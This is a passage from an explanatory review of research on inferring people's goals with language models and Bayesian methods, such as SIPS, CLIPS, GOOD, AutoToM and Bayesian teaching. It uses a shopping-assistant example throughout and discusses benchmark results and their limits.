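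In the experiment, 100 participants each saw eight of 16 scenarios and typed in guesses as the stacking went on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the responses, which came from participants who never updated their guesses or never removed one. They compared people's guesses with those from open-ended SIPS, exact inference over every possible word, and pure guessing, which used the proposals without any planning. They measured similarity as the overlap between two probability distributions divided by their union, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

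| Method | Similarity to people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Pure guessing | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | under 0.01 |

The ranges cover samples of 2 to 50 particles. The advantage in similarity is small, and the researchers had tuned the proposals and the number of particles to match people's guesses. Two random halves of the participants had a similarity of 0.44 to each other, so all three methods left much unexplained. The gain in speed is more impressive, since open-ended SIPS was at least seven times as fast as exact inference without losing accuracy.

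Oddly, the approximation was more accurate than the exact calculation. Presumably the prior or the planning model was somewhat wrong about the scenarios, and the language model's proposals happened to be biased in a way that offset the error. That bias might not help in other scenarios.

Some scenarios were garden paths, in which the first moves seem to spell one word but only clear the way for another. In one of them, people and open-ended SIPS with two particles both kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after the moves no longer suggested those words. Pure guessing did not, because it stores no earlier guesses. With more particles, open-ended SIPS received more new proposals at each step and mostly avoided the mistake. This supports the two-particle version as a model of people, but the designer of a shopping assistant would want more particles.

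Other scenarios had uncommon words as their goals. For "chump", most people thought of "jump" or "hump" and didn't guess the answer until the last move. Open-ended SIPS with two particles did the same, because it rarely proposed the word. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves earlier, despite its low prior. Evidence can outweigh a low prior only if the goal is among the candidates.

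The proposals in this experiment came from a simple letter-sequence model, which predicts each letter from the few before it. The results therefore support the design, but they are not evidence that a large language model would propose goals well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention language models only as a possible source of proposals in future work. When they fitted the letter-sequence model to the raw frequencies of words in text, it matched people's guesses poorly. Drawing more samples did not fix this, and they had to flatten the frequencies first. Similarly, what people write about most often may be a poor guide to what a particular shopper wants.

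### Rules that a language model writes and revises

Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a language model to propose hypotheses about hidden rules rather than people's goals. Most of their tests used a version of the board game Zendo, in which a scene of coloured blocks either obeys or breaks a secret rule, such as "there's a small blue". The player sees one scene that obeys the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each one obeys it. The player then judges eight test scenes, half of which obey the rule.

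GPT-4 Turbo wrote candidate rules in English, and GPT-3.5 translated each rule into code that could check a scene. After each new result, the algorithm picked the rules that fitted worst and had the language model suggest small changes to them. In one game, the algorithm kept the rule "there must be a blue block" until a scene with a blue block broke the secret rule. The model then changed it to "there must be a blue block touching a red block". The algorithm left rules that already fitted unchanged, which reduced the number of calls to the model.

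The researchers made the proposal probability computable by turning the model's output into a list. They ran the model at a temperature of zero, so it always chose the most probable next token and the same prompt should give the same suggestions. They then pooled these suggestions with the existing rules and drew from the pool uniformly. Every rule in the pool has the same proposal probability, so dividing by it does not change the relative weights. With their other simplifications, a rule's weight reduces to its prior, which favours short rules, times the probability of all the results so far. The evidence also affects which rules get into the pool, but it enters each weight only once.

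This method judged an average of 6.55 of the eight test scenes correctly, where random guessing would average 4. Human players averaged 5.26 in an earlier study, and a language model that played the game directly, without tracking weighted hypotheses, averaged 4.60. The next-best method, which averaged 6.18, also had a language model write and refine rules but started over each round. The 0.37-point gap between the two methods is about twice its standard error. In a second set of puzzles, about which objects make a machine light up, the new method completely solved 7 of 20 and the next-best method solved 3. Keeping and revising a pool of hypotheses looks promising, but the samples are small.

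The experiments also show that ordinary language helps by expressing a rule that a formal language can't. Other researchers had designed a formal language specifically for Zendo, but it can't express "the majority of blocks are red," so a method using it could never have found that rule. The language-model method and human players each learned the rule 30% to 40% of the time.

These conditions were easier than those a shopping assistant would face. The rules were short, the feedback was always correct, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts to suit the game. In the first prompt, they told the model to propose simple rules and avoid negative ones such as "there is no green block". This improved performance, even though one of the ten secret rules was "nothing is upright". A similar instruction in a shop would make the model less likely to propose "no dairy".

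### How many draws it takes

Suppose the language model proposes the shopper's true goal, in some recognizable wording, with probability $q$ on each draw. A single draw misses it with probability $1-q$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them miss with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the probability of coverage is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

| $q$ | 20 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
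| 0.02 | 33% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.002 | 4% | 18% | 86% |

If a goal comes up once in fifty draws, an assistant that asks for 20 candidates will probably miss it, but one that asks for 100 will usually find it. A goal that comes up once in five hundred draws needs about ten times as many draws for the same chance.

The formula can also overestimate coverage if we apply it to an average. Suppose the model proposes the true goal with probability 0.04 for half of all shoppers and never proposes it for the other half. The average $q$ is 0.02, which suggests coverage of 87% with 100 draws. Actual coverage is 49%, because the draws cover nearly all of the first group and none of the second. The average hides the shoppers whose goals the model hardly ever proposes.

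A repetitive model is less likely to propose rare goals. It also makes double counting worse. If the model proposes goal A in 99% of draws and B in 1%, weighting the draws by likelihood alone could put the belief in A above 0.99 when it should be 0.80. Dividing each weight by the goal's proposal probability corrects this, but only if B is drawn at least once. With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that B is never drawn, which leaves the belief in A at 1.

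### Repetition in the output of language models

Researchers have documented this kind of repetition mostly in creative writing and brainstorming. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so an assistant that draws proposals from several models might gain less variety than expected.

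Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the high similarity with 15 newer models, with an average of 0.805. But they question what it means, because two responses to the same request share a topic, length and style even if their ideas differ. When they compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for these shared features, though less than the original comparison implied.

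Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a candle in 2.3%, about as rare as the goal with $q = 0.02$. Many of the rarer comparisons came from responses that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that gave only one metaphor. A model that gives one answer at a time may therefore seldom or never mention an idea that it would include in a list.

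Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how varied people's own metaphors would be, since neither study collected a reliable set of human responses. That is a fair objection to the claim that language models make human culture more uniform, but it matters less for goal inference. Most shoppers might well want what the model most often proposes, but the assistant would still fail a shopper who wants something else.

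There are two competing explanations for the repetition, though both could be true. Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, often on people's judgements of which response is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to typicality bias in those judgements, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes it to a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and proves that majority preferences can end up with far more than their share of the output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced the loss to training on preferences, after which 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers with only one meaning. But those questions are factual, and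 a model should often give the same answer to a factual question every time.

### Getting more varied proposals

The easiest remedies for repetitive responses change how the assistant samples from the model. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which excludes tokens below a probability threshold that rises with the model's confidence, but 61% of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has not been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

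Rewording the request can make a model repeat its most common idea less often. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In an experiment on 12 topics, the two strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. This could help an assistant by making the model propose its less common goals more often. It isn't clear that the rewordings produced new ideas. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant, and many more of the responses could not be classified.

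Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for several responses at once, with a probability for each. For the shopper, the prompt might be "Give five reasons why someone would buy oat milk, with the probability of each." Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with direct requests. Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used a set of simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 67% of the answers after 20 attempts and 93% after 100. The better of two verbalized sampling prompts covered 62% and 87%. With a small Llama model, the two approaches were about equal. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 added only one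 percentage point to GPT-4o's coverage under the plain request.

The probabilities a model states may still be useful. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), language models often fail to sample from a distribution that they can describe accurately, so it may be better to ask the model for each goal's prior probability than to count how often it proposes that goal. But if the prompt mentions the oat milk, the numbers are the model's posterior, and multiplying them by the likelihood of buying oat milk would count the purchase twice.

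Developers can also change the training. *Diverse Preference Learning* separates the part of the objective that controls variety from the part that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on mathematics and code. Both methods require the ability to train the model, which the designer of a shopping assistant often lacks.

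An assistant can also vary the prompt by having the model revise its existing candidates. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran their Zendo methods with 15, 75 and 150 hypotheses per round. The method that started afresh each time gained nothing from the extra hypotheses, scoring 6.15, 6.18 and 5.83. The method that revised its rules rose from 6.15 to 6.55 and then fell to 6.38. The rise is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance, but a real gain is plausible because each request for a revision contains a different failing rule, which gives the model a different starting point. After the shopper refuses the yoghurt, an assistant could ask for changes to "wants the healthiest", which differs by only a few words from "wants healthy food without dairy".

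## How candidate goals are scored against words and actions

With only two goals on a list, a designer can choose by hand the probability that a shopper who "wants the healthiest" buys oat milk. When a language model generates the goals, the designer can't choose these probabilities in advance, so the assistant needs a procedure that computes the likelihood of anything the person does or says under any candidate goal. Researchers have computed this likelihood with a planning program, taken it from a language model that plays the person, and asked a language model directly what is likely.

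### Scoring an action by its cost

Inverse planning scores a goal by how sensible the person's actions would be if they were pursuing it. The planning program needs the goal in a form it can test and a model of the environment that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and each action's cost and effects. For a goal $g$ and an action $a$ in state $s$, the program estimates $Q_g(s,a)$, the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The Boltzmann formula then gives the action's likelihood, using $-Q_g(s,a)$ as the reward, so actions with a lower total cost are more probable.

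Suppose a player in a maze can go left or right. The yellow gem is six steps away by the left path and eight by the right, and the blue gem is eight steps away by the left path and six by the right. With $\beta = 1$, a player who wants the yellow gem goes left with probability 0.88, and one who wants the blue gem goes left with probability 0.12. If the two goals start out equally probable, one step to the left raises the probability of the yellow goal to 0.88. If the left path were two steps shorter than the right for both gems, the step would have probability 0.88 under either goal, and the probability of the yellow goal would stay at 0.5. Early actions often serve several goals, so a planner may have to observe the player for a long time before it can tell which goal the player has.

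An instruction can distinguish between candidate goals sooner than actions alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that scores actions and instructions together. The paper tests it on Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems, keys open doors of their own colour, and a robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors. The player takes some steps and then gives one instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?"

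CLIPS gets from a goal to the probability of that sentence in stages:

1. For each goal, the planner works out a joint plan for the player and the robot.
2. CLIPS takes the important actions from the next part of the plan, such as handing over a key, and picks a few of them at random to make a command in a formal notation.
3. A language model receives a handful of commands paired with ordinary sentences, and supplies the probability that someone would put this command in the observed words.

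If $u$ is the sentence, $c$ a command and $\pi$ the plan for a goal, then

$$P(u \mid s, \pi) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

In CLIPS, a planner determines which commands would serve each goal. The language model only scores how natural "Can you pass me the red key?" is as a way to express a particular command, without evaluating the goal itself. For each goal, CLIPS multiplies the resulting score for the words by the likelihood of the player's actions.

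Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, which have no further training after pretraining, for the third stage because these spread their probability more widely. A model that concentrates probability on one phrasing might give almost none to an equally natural sentence. CLIPS also leaves the robot's actions out of the likelihood so that the robot doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence of the human's goal. The joint plan covers both players, so a robot that has stood still so far could otherwise infer that the human must want something that requires no help.

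The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal. VirtualHome is a simulated household where the goals are tasks like laying a table. The last column shows each method's correlation with the average goal judgements of 100 participants on the gem puzzles.

| Method | Gem puzzles | VirtualHome | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
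| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. Together with the instruction, they added a good deal, because they showed which of several red keys the player meant. In one puzzle, the player asked for a single red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS collected both. The comparison with GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, is less informative because the model is now old and received only the final frame of an animation that people watched in full. The tests also included only 30 gem puzzles and 25 household problems, written to vary how much the actions and words revealed about the goal.

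CLIPS goes through every goal and every command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept will not work once there are too many of them. They suggest sampling instead, with a language model proposing the commands. CLIPS also needs a correct model of the environment, and that requirement is harder to relax. If the planner's map leaves out a back door, a player who walks towards it will seem to be moving away from the gem behind it, and the planner will count those steps as evidence against the true goal. Scoring is also difficult when actions take equal effort, such as reaching for oat milk or cow's milk on a supermarket shelf. The likelihood then depends almost entirely on how well each carton serves the goal, and the planner can't work that out until something else has turned "wants the healthiest" into a number for each product.

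### Letting a language model write the planner's model

Someone had to write the rules of the gem puzzles in a formal planning language before CLIPS could use them. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for this step. LIRAS starts from the written instructions for a task and a series of pictures of someone doing it. Gemini first translates the instructions into a planning program with types of object, possible actions and their effects. It then writes a model of the person, which specifies what goals they might have, what they can see and how much effort each action might take. It also converts each picture into a formal state, one grid square at a time. An inverse planning program then does the inference.

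The most informative of their tests keep the pictures the same and change the rules. In the standard gem puzzle, a key opens one door of its own colour. In other versions, a door needs two keys, a key opens every door of its colour, or a key opens only a door of a different colour. A player who picks up a red key is probably heading for a red door under the standard rule, but certainly isn't if keys open only doors of a different colour. A system that relied on the usual link between red keys and red doors would get that last case wrong.

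Ying and colleagues compared the answers with people's judgements on these puzzles and on two older experiments, one about a student choosing a food truck and one about an astronaut crossing difficult ground. LIRAS agreed with people substantially better than Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoning in words, whose answers on some tasks were negatively correlated with people's. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, did well on some tasks and poorly on others. In another comparison, the researchers had Gemini, instead of the planner, do the inference from the formal model Gemini had written. This version did significantly worse than the full system, so the planner contributes something beyond the formal description of the problem.

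These conditions suited the method because the researchers told the model which actions were possible and how large the grid was, and the instructions left almost nothing about the rules uncertain. For each problem, LIRAS used the first program that ran from start to finish. But a program can run with a wrong rule in it, such as one that uses up a key that should be reusable, and every likelihood computed from it will then be wrong. Ying and colleagues found little variation between the programs that ran, which they attribute to the complete instructions. Someone asking for help in a kitchen leaves out most of the rules, so a cautious assistant would keep several programs and assign each a probability.

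### Role-playing the speaker

A planner is little use with a remark like "I'd like something sweet", which doesn't describe a step in any plan. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, get a likelihood from the language model alone. Their system, GOOD, tells the model to role-play a person who wants $g$, gives it the conversation so far, and reads off the probability of each token in the person's actual reply. If the reply $u$ consists of tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and $h$ is the conversation before it, then

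$$\log P(u \mid h, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}, h, g)$$

For each candidate goal, GOOD has the model play someone with that goal and measures how probable the person's words are. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable when the model plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles. The method takes only the transcript and the list of goals as inputs, with no map and no $\beta$. The model reads the transcript once per candidate goal and doesn't have to write anything. However, the method needs the probabilities of words that the model did not choose, which Ma and colleagues could get only from open models such as Llama.

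GOOD also includes an "Unspecified Goal" candidate, for which the prompt tells the model only to role-play a human. If this candidate explains the reply best, GOOD asks a language model for new goals. Suppose the list contains only cocoa and noodles and the person says "I'd like something refreshing". That reply is more probable from a person with no stated goal than from someone who wants either of those, so the list needs extending. This improves on a fixed list, which gives no such warning, but it still won't detect a wrong goal that fits fairly well. For example, "wants the healthiest" explains a request for oat milk better than no stated goal does, so a shopper with a dairy allergy might never trigger a search for "avoids dairy".

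Ma and colleagues tested the likelihoods on their own using multiple-choice questions with five answers each. GPT-4o-mini rephrased every answer four times, and the 20 rephrasings served as candidate goals. A trial counted as a success if the candidate that made the original correct answer most probable was a rephrasing of that answer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 94.4% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter one 88.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these figures by one or two percentage points. The results show that the method can match a sentence with its paraphrase, but inferring "avoids dairy" from "oat milk, please" is harder because one is not a paraphrase of the other.

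Ma and colleagues also tested the whole system on shopping and on a simulated household robot. GPT-4o-mini played the person, following profiles such as someone baking a chocolate cake with a gluten allergy. They compared GOOD with a version without likelihoods, which asks a language model to name the most likely goal, and a version without goals, which acts directly on the conversation. Human raters preferred GOOD to the version without likelihoods in both settings. Their ratings showed no significant advantage over the version without goals, although a language model's ratings did show one for shopping. With 13 human ratings for shopping and 19 for the robot, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. So far, the results are a reason to compute likelihoods rather than ask a language model to choose the most likely goal, but not a strong reason to track explicit goals rather than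 use the transcript alone.

### What token probabilities also measure

The probability of a reply depends on what the person wants to convey and on how they put it. If $m$ is the message and only one message fits the reply, then

$$P(u \mid g) = P(m \mid g)\, P(u \mid m, g)$$

The assistant mostly needs the first factor, the probability that someone with this goal would ask for oat milk, but role-play returns the product of both factors. If the model tends to write bargain hunters as casual speakers, "Oat milk, cheers" will count as evidence of wanting a bargain. The wording of the goal also affects the score. "No dairy for me" will probably score higher under "avoids dairy" than under "doesn't eat milk products", because the goal and the reply share a word. CLIPS largely avoids these problems because its language model is given the command and not the goal. When only one command fits the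 sentence, $P(u \mid c)$ is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule.

Wording sometimes carries information. "I can't have dairy" suggests an allergy more strongly than "I'm off dairy," so an assistant that ignored all differences in phrasing would lose useful evidence.

Long replies can also make the assistant overconfident, because small errors in the token probabilities compound. Suppose that, for reasons of style alone, the model makes each token of a 40-token reply 5% more probable under one goal than under another. The likelihood ratio is then $1.05^{40}$, or about 7, which raises a belief of 0.5 in the first goal to 0.88, even if the shopper said nothing relevant. Length alone doesn't favour any candidate, since all of them are scored on the same reply.

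Dividing the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens removes most of this effect but also weakens good evidence. If the word "allergic" is 100 times as probable under one goal as under another, and the other 19 tokens of the sentence are equally probable under both, averaging reduces the ratio from 100 to 1.26. Another option is to have a language model compare sets of goals in pairs, without using token probabilities.

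### One request scored in two ways

Suppose a gem puzzle has two candidate goals, a yellow gem behind a red door and a red gem behind a blue door. The player says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

In CLIPS's method, the plan for the yellow gem is for the robot to hand over the red key and the player to unlock the red door. If a command mentions one of these actions at random, a request for the red key has probability 0.5. The plan for the red gem uses the blue key, but the Boltzmann formula allows for an occasional pointless move, so a request for the red key might still have probability 0.02 under that plan. If the language model gives the player's sentence a probability of 0.1 once the command is known, the two likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.002. With equal priors, the probability that the player wants the yellow gem is then 0.96. It would still be 0.96 if the player had said "Chuck us the red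 key, would you?" and the language model had given that sentence a probability of 0.0001, because this number multiplies both likelihoods.

For role-play, suppose a language model gives every word of the request the same probability in both roles, except for "red". The model associates wanting the red gem with saying "red", so it gives the word a probability of 0.6 in that role and 0.2 in the role of someone who wants the yellow gem. The probability that the person wants the yellow gem is then $0.2/(0.2+0.6)$, or 0.25. The planner and the role-play reach opposite conclusions from the same request, and the planner is right, because a red key doesn't help the person reach the red gem.

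The numbers are invented, and a strong model with the map in its prompt might well avoid the mistake. But it would have to do so without writing out any reasoning, because the method takes the probabilities of the player's words directly from the model.

The advantage reverses when our shopper says, "My sister's staying, and milk makes her ill." No command in CLIPS corresponds to this remark, so it would be about equally improbable under every plan and would hardly change the belief about the shopper's goal. A role-playing model should assign the remark a much higher probability if the speaker needs dairy-free food for a guest than if they don't.

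The obvious compromise is to score actions with a planner and remarks with role-play, then multiply the two likelihoods. The designer would have to watch the relative size of the two likelihoods, because the step to the left in the maze favoured one gem by about 7 to 1, and accidents of style in a single long reply could cancel that.

### A language model inside a Bayesian model

A person's actions often depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Someone looking for salmon will open the microwave only if they think the salmon might be there. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a small Bayesian model of how beliefs and goals influence actions in each problem, and uses a language model to fill in the probabilities. The system answers questions that test theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want from their behavior.

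AutoToM first extracts the events from a story. It chooses the relevant variables from a list that includes the person's observations, beliefs and goals, and has the language model propose a few values for each. It then prompts the model with short questions, such as whether an action is likely given a certain goal and belief, with "likely" and "unlikely" as the possible answers. It combines the answers into a posterior over the variable being inferred. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable or an earlier event and repeats the inference.

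In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she then starts arranging them. A model containing only the state of the roses, her observation and her belief gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. After AutoToM added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rose to 0.97, since she would be unlikely to use roses she thought were ruined.

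To decide when to stop, AutoToM uses a score that rises with certainty and falls slightly with each hidden variable. For a question with two possible answers and three hidden variables, it accepts the result once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. This score cannot show whether the answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer also ends the search.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o inside AutoToM with GPT-4o answering the questions directly. The five benchmarks cover stories and household videos, and include questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. MMToM-QA tests inferences about one person in a household, and MuMA-ToM tests inferences about people who may be helping or hindering each other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first version of the paper, from February 2025.

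| Questions | GPT-4o | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks, average | 63.4 | 80.9 |
| Goals in MMToM-QA | 32.3 | 62.3 |
| Goals in MuMA-ToM | 57.0 | 77.0 |

AutoToM's improvement on goal questions is large, although 62.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. GPT-4o did worse than guessing on the same questions, so something must have misled it consistently. AutoToM used about 30 calls to the language model and 11,000 tokens per question. Models specified by hand raised the average only to 82.7%, so choosing the variables automatically lowered accuracy only slightly. For the later conference version, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *AutoToM*, gives the averages as 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for o3-mini, a smaller gap than the one between AutoToM and GPT-4o.

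Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of error that AutoToM makes. It sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, it can misestimate likelihoods when hypotheses are similar, and it can leave out an important variable. The second error would be serious for a shopping assistant, which has to distinguish "avoids dairy" from "is vegan".

The form of the questions probably contributes to this. One of the prompts includes the instruction, "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." Under that instruction, buying oat milk is likely both for someone who avoids dairy and for someone who just wants a drink. A true likelihood would be lower for the second person, who could buy any drink in the shop. If the shop sells 50 drinks, the probability of oat milk might be 0.02. Judging only whether an action is compatible with a goal ignores the other things the person might have done,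 so vague goals score too well.

The prompts also contain hints suited to the tests. One hint is that a person who wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it, which is very close to the situations in MuMA-ToM. Accuracy on that benchmark may therefore overstate how well the method would handle unfamiliar kinds of goals.

### Asking for the belief directly

The simplest alternative is to skip the likelihoods, show a language model all the candidate goals and all the actions, and ask how probable each goal is. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on standard planning problems. The models received the formal rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the person's actions in order, but no worked examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. They had to give every goal a score, with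 the scores adding up to one.

The researchers used two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two smaller open ones, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B. The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by lorry, and robots moving containers at a dock. On average, the campus problems had two candidate goals, the delivery and dock problems had about seven, and the block problems had 20.

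The study's comparison method is based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take. If the only way to a gem is through a red door, then opening that door is a landmark for the gem. Each goal's score is the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions. The method doesn't compute a full plan for every goal, which would take much more computation, so the study doesn't compare language models with inverse planning of the kind in CLIPS.

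An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score. The table gives the percentage correct over all four domains.

| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 7 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 21 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

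GPT-OSS-20B seems to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce, but it does so by naming more goals. With 10% of the actions, it returned an average of 4.9 tied goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. A five-way tie does little to identify the person's goal, though it does reflect the model's uncertainty. With all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B returned an average of 1.3 goals and was nearly always right.

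Gusmão and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that GPT-4o relies on its general knowledge of the domain and never improves with more evidence. Its accuracy was about the same with 10% and 100% of the evidence, but it named fewer goals at 100%, and its precision, which penalises naming extra goals, doubled from 16% to 32%. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so GPT-4o could not work through the actions in writing before it answered. Qwen's results probably reflect its ability to produce an answer more than its inferences, because it returned close to zero goals per problem in most conditions.

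In the dock problems, GPT-5.4 was given every action of the complete plan and usually chose a single goal, but it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 93% for the landmark method. The task no longer required guessing about the person, since anyone could follow the actions from the starting state and check which candidate goal had come true. But the plans averaged more than 50 actions, and GPT-5.4 evidently failed to track them correctly. A short program or a planner could do this check reliably, so there is a good case for using one for long sequences of actions wherever the rules of the environment are known.

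## Whether a language model can update its own beliefs about a user

A planner helps when the evidence is a long sequence of actions, but a shopper usually reveals only a few choices that don't follow a plan. A language model might infer the shopper's tastes directly from those choices, which would make much of the explicit calculation with candidate goals, likelihoods and weights unnecessary.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A model that learns to predict text from many kinds of writer does better if it works out which kind it is reading. If $z$ stands for the hidden source of a text and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens so far, the ideal prediction of the next token is

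$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz$$

The second factor is a posterior over sources, so a perfect predictor would behave as if it applied Bayes' rule to every prompt. *Everything Is Prediction* presents this account and a serious difficulty for it. Reordering independent examples changes the predictions of real language models, though it should not change a Bayesian's belief.

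### Recommending flights to a simulated traveller

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a task with an exact right answer. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and recommends one. The simulated traveller then reveals which flight they prefer. This is always the flight with the highest reward, which is a weighted sum of the four features. Each hidden weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible travellers, excluding the one whose weights are all zero.

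With only 624 possible travellers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, then eliminates those who would have chosen differently from the user. Suppose the user picks a short direct flight for $750 over a long one with two stops for $100. That eliminates anyone who cares only about saving money, but it leaves people who want a short flight, people who dislike stops and even people who like to pay more. The program averages the preferences of the remaining travellers and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. On new sets of flights, it chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

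None of the eight language models came close to 81% without extra training. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini improved from 40% to 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, and the best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers improved from 39% to 47%, so the task is hard for humans too.

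Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma's performance by asking it to reason step by step, giving it the features as plain numbers and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. None of this helped. Its accuracy also stayed at 38% when they told it what the Bayesian Assistant had concluded about the traveller. Updating was evidently only part of the problem, because the model also failed to apply a belief it was given.

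The researchers also tested a partly explicit method. They asked each model to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then applied the Bayesian Assistant's rule to the ratings to choose a flight. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%, but the small Qwen model's fell from 37% to 34%.

### Training on guesses and training on true answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 example conversations. In one version of the training, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the traveller preferred. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, including the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

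| Model | Trained on | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | nothing extra | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | true answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | nothing extra | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | true answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | nothing extra | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | true answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

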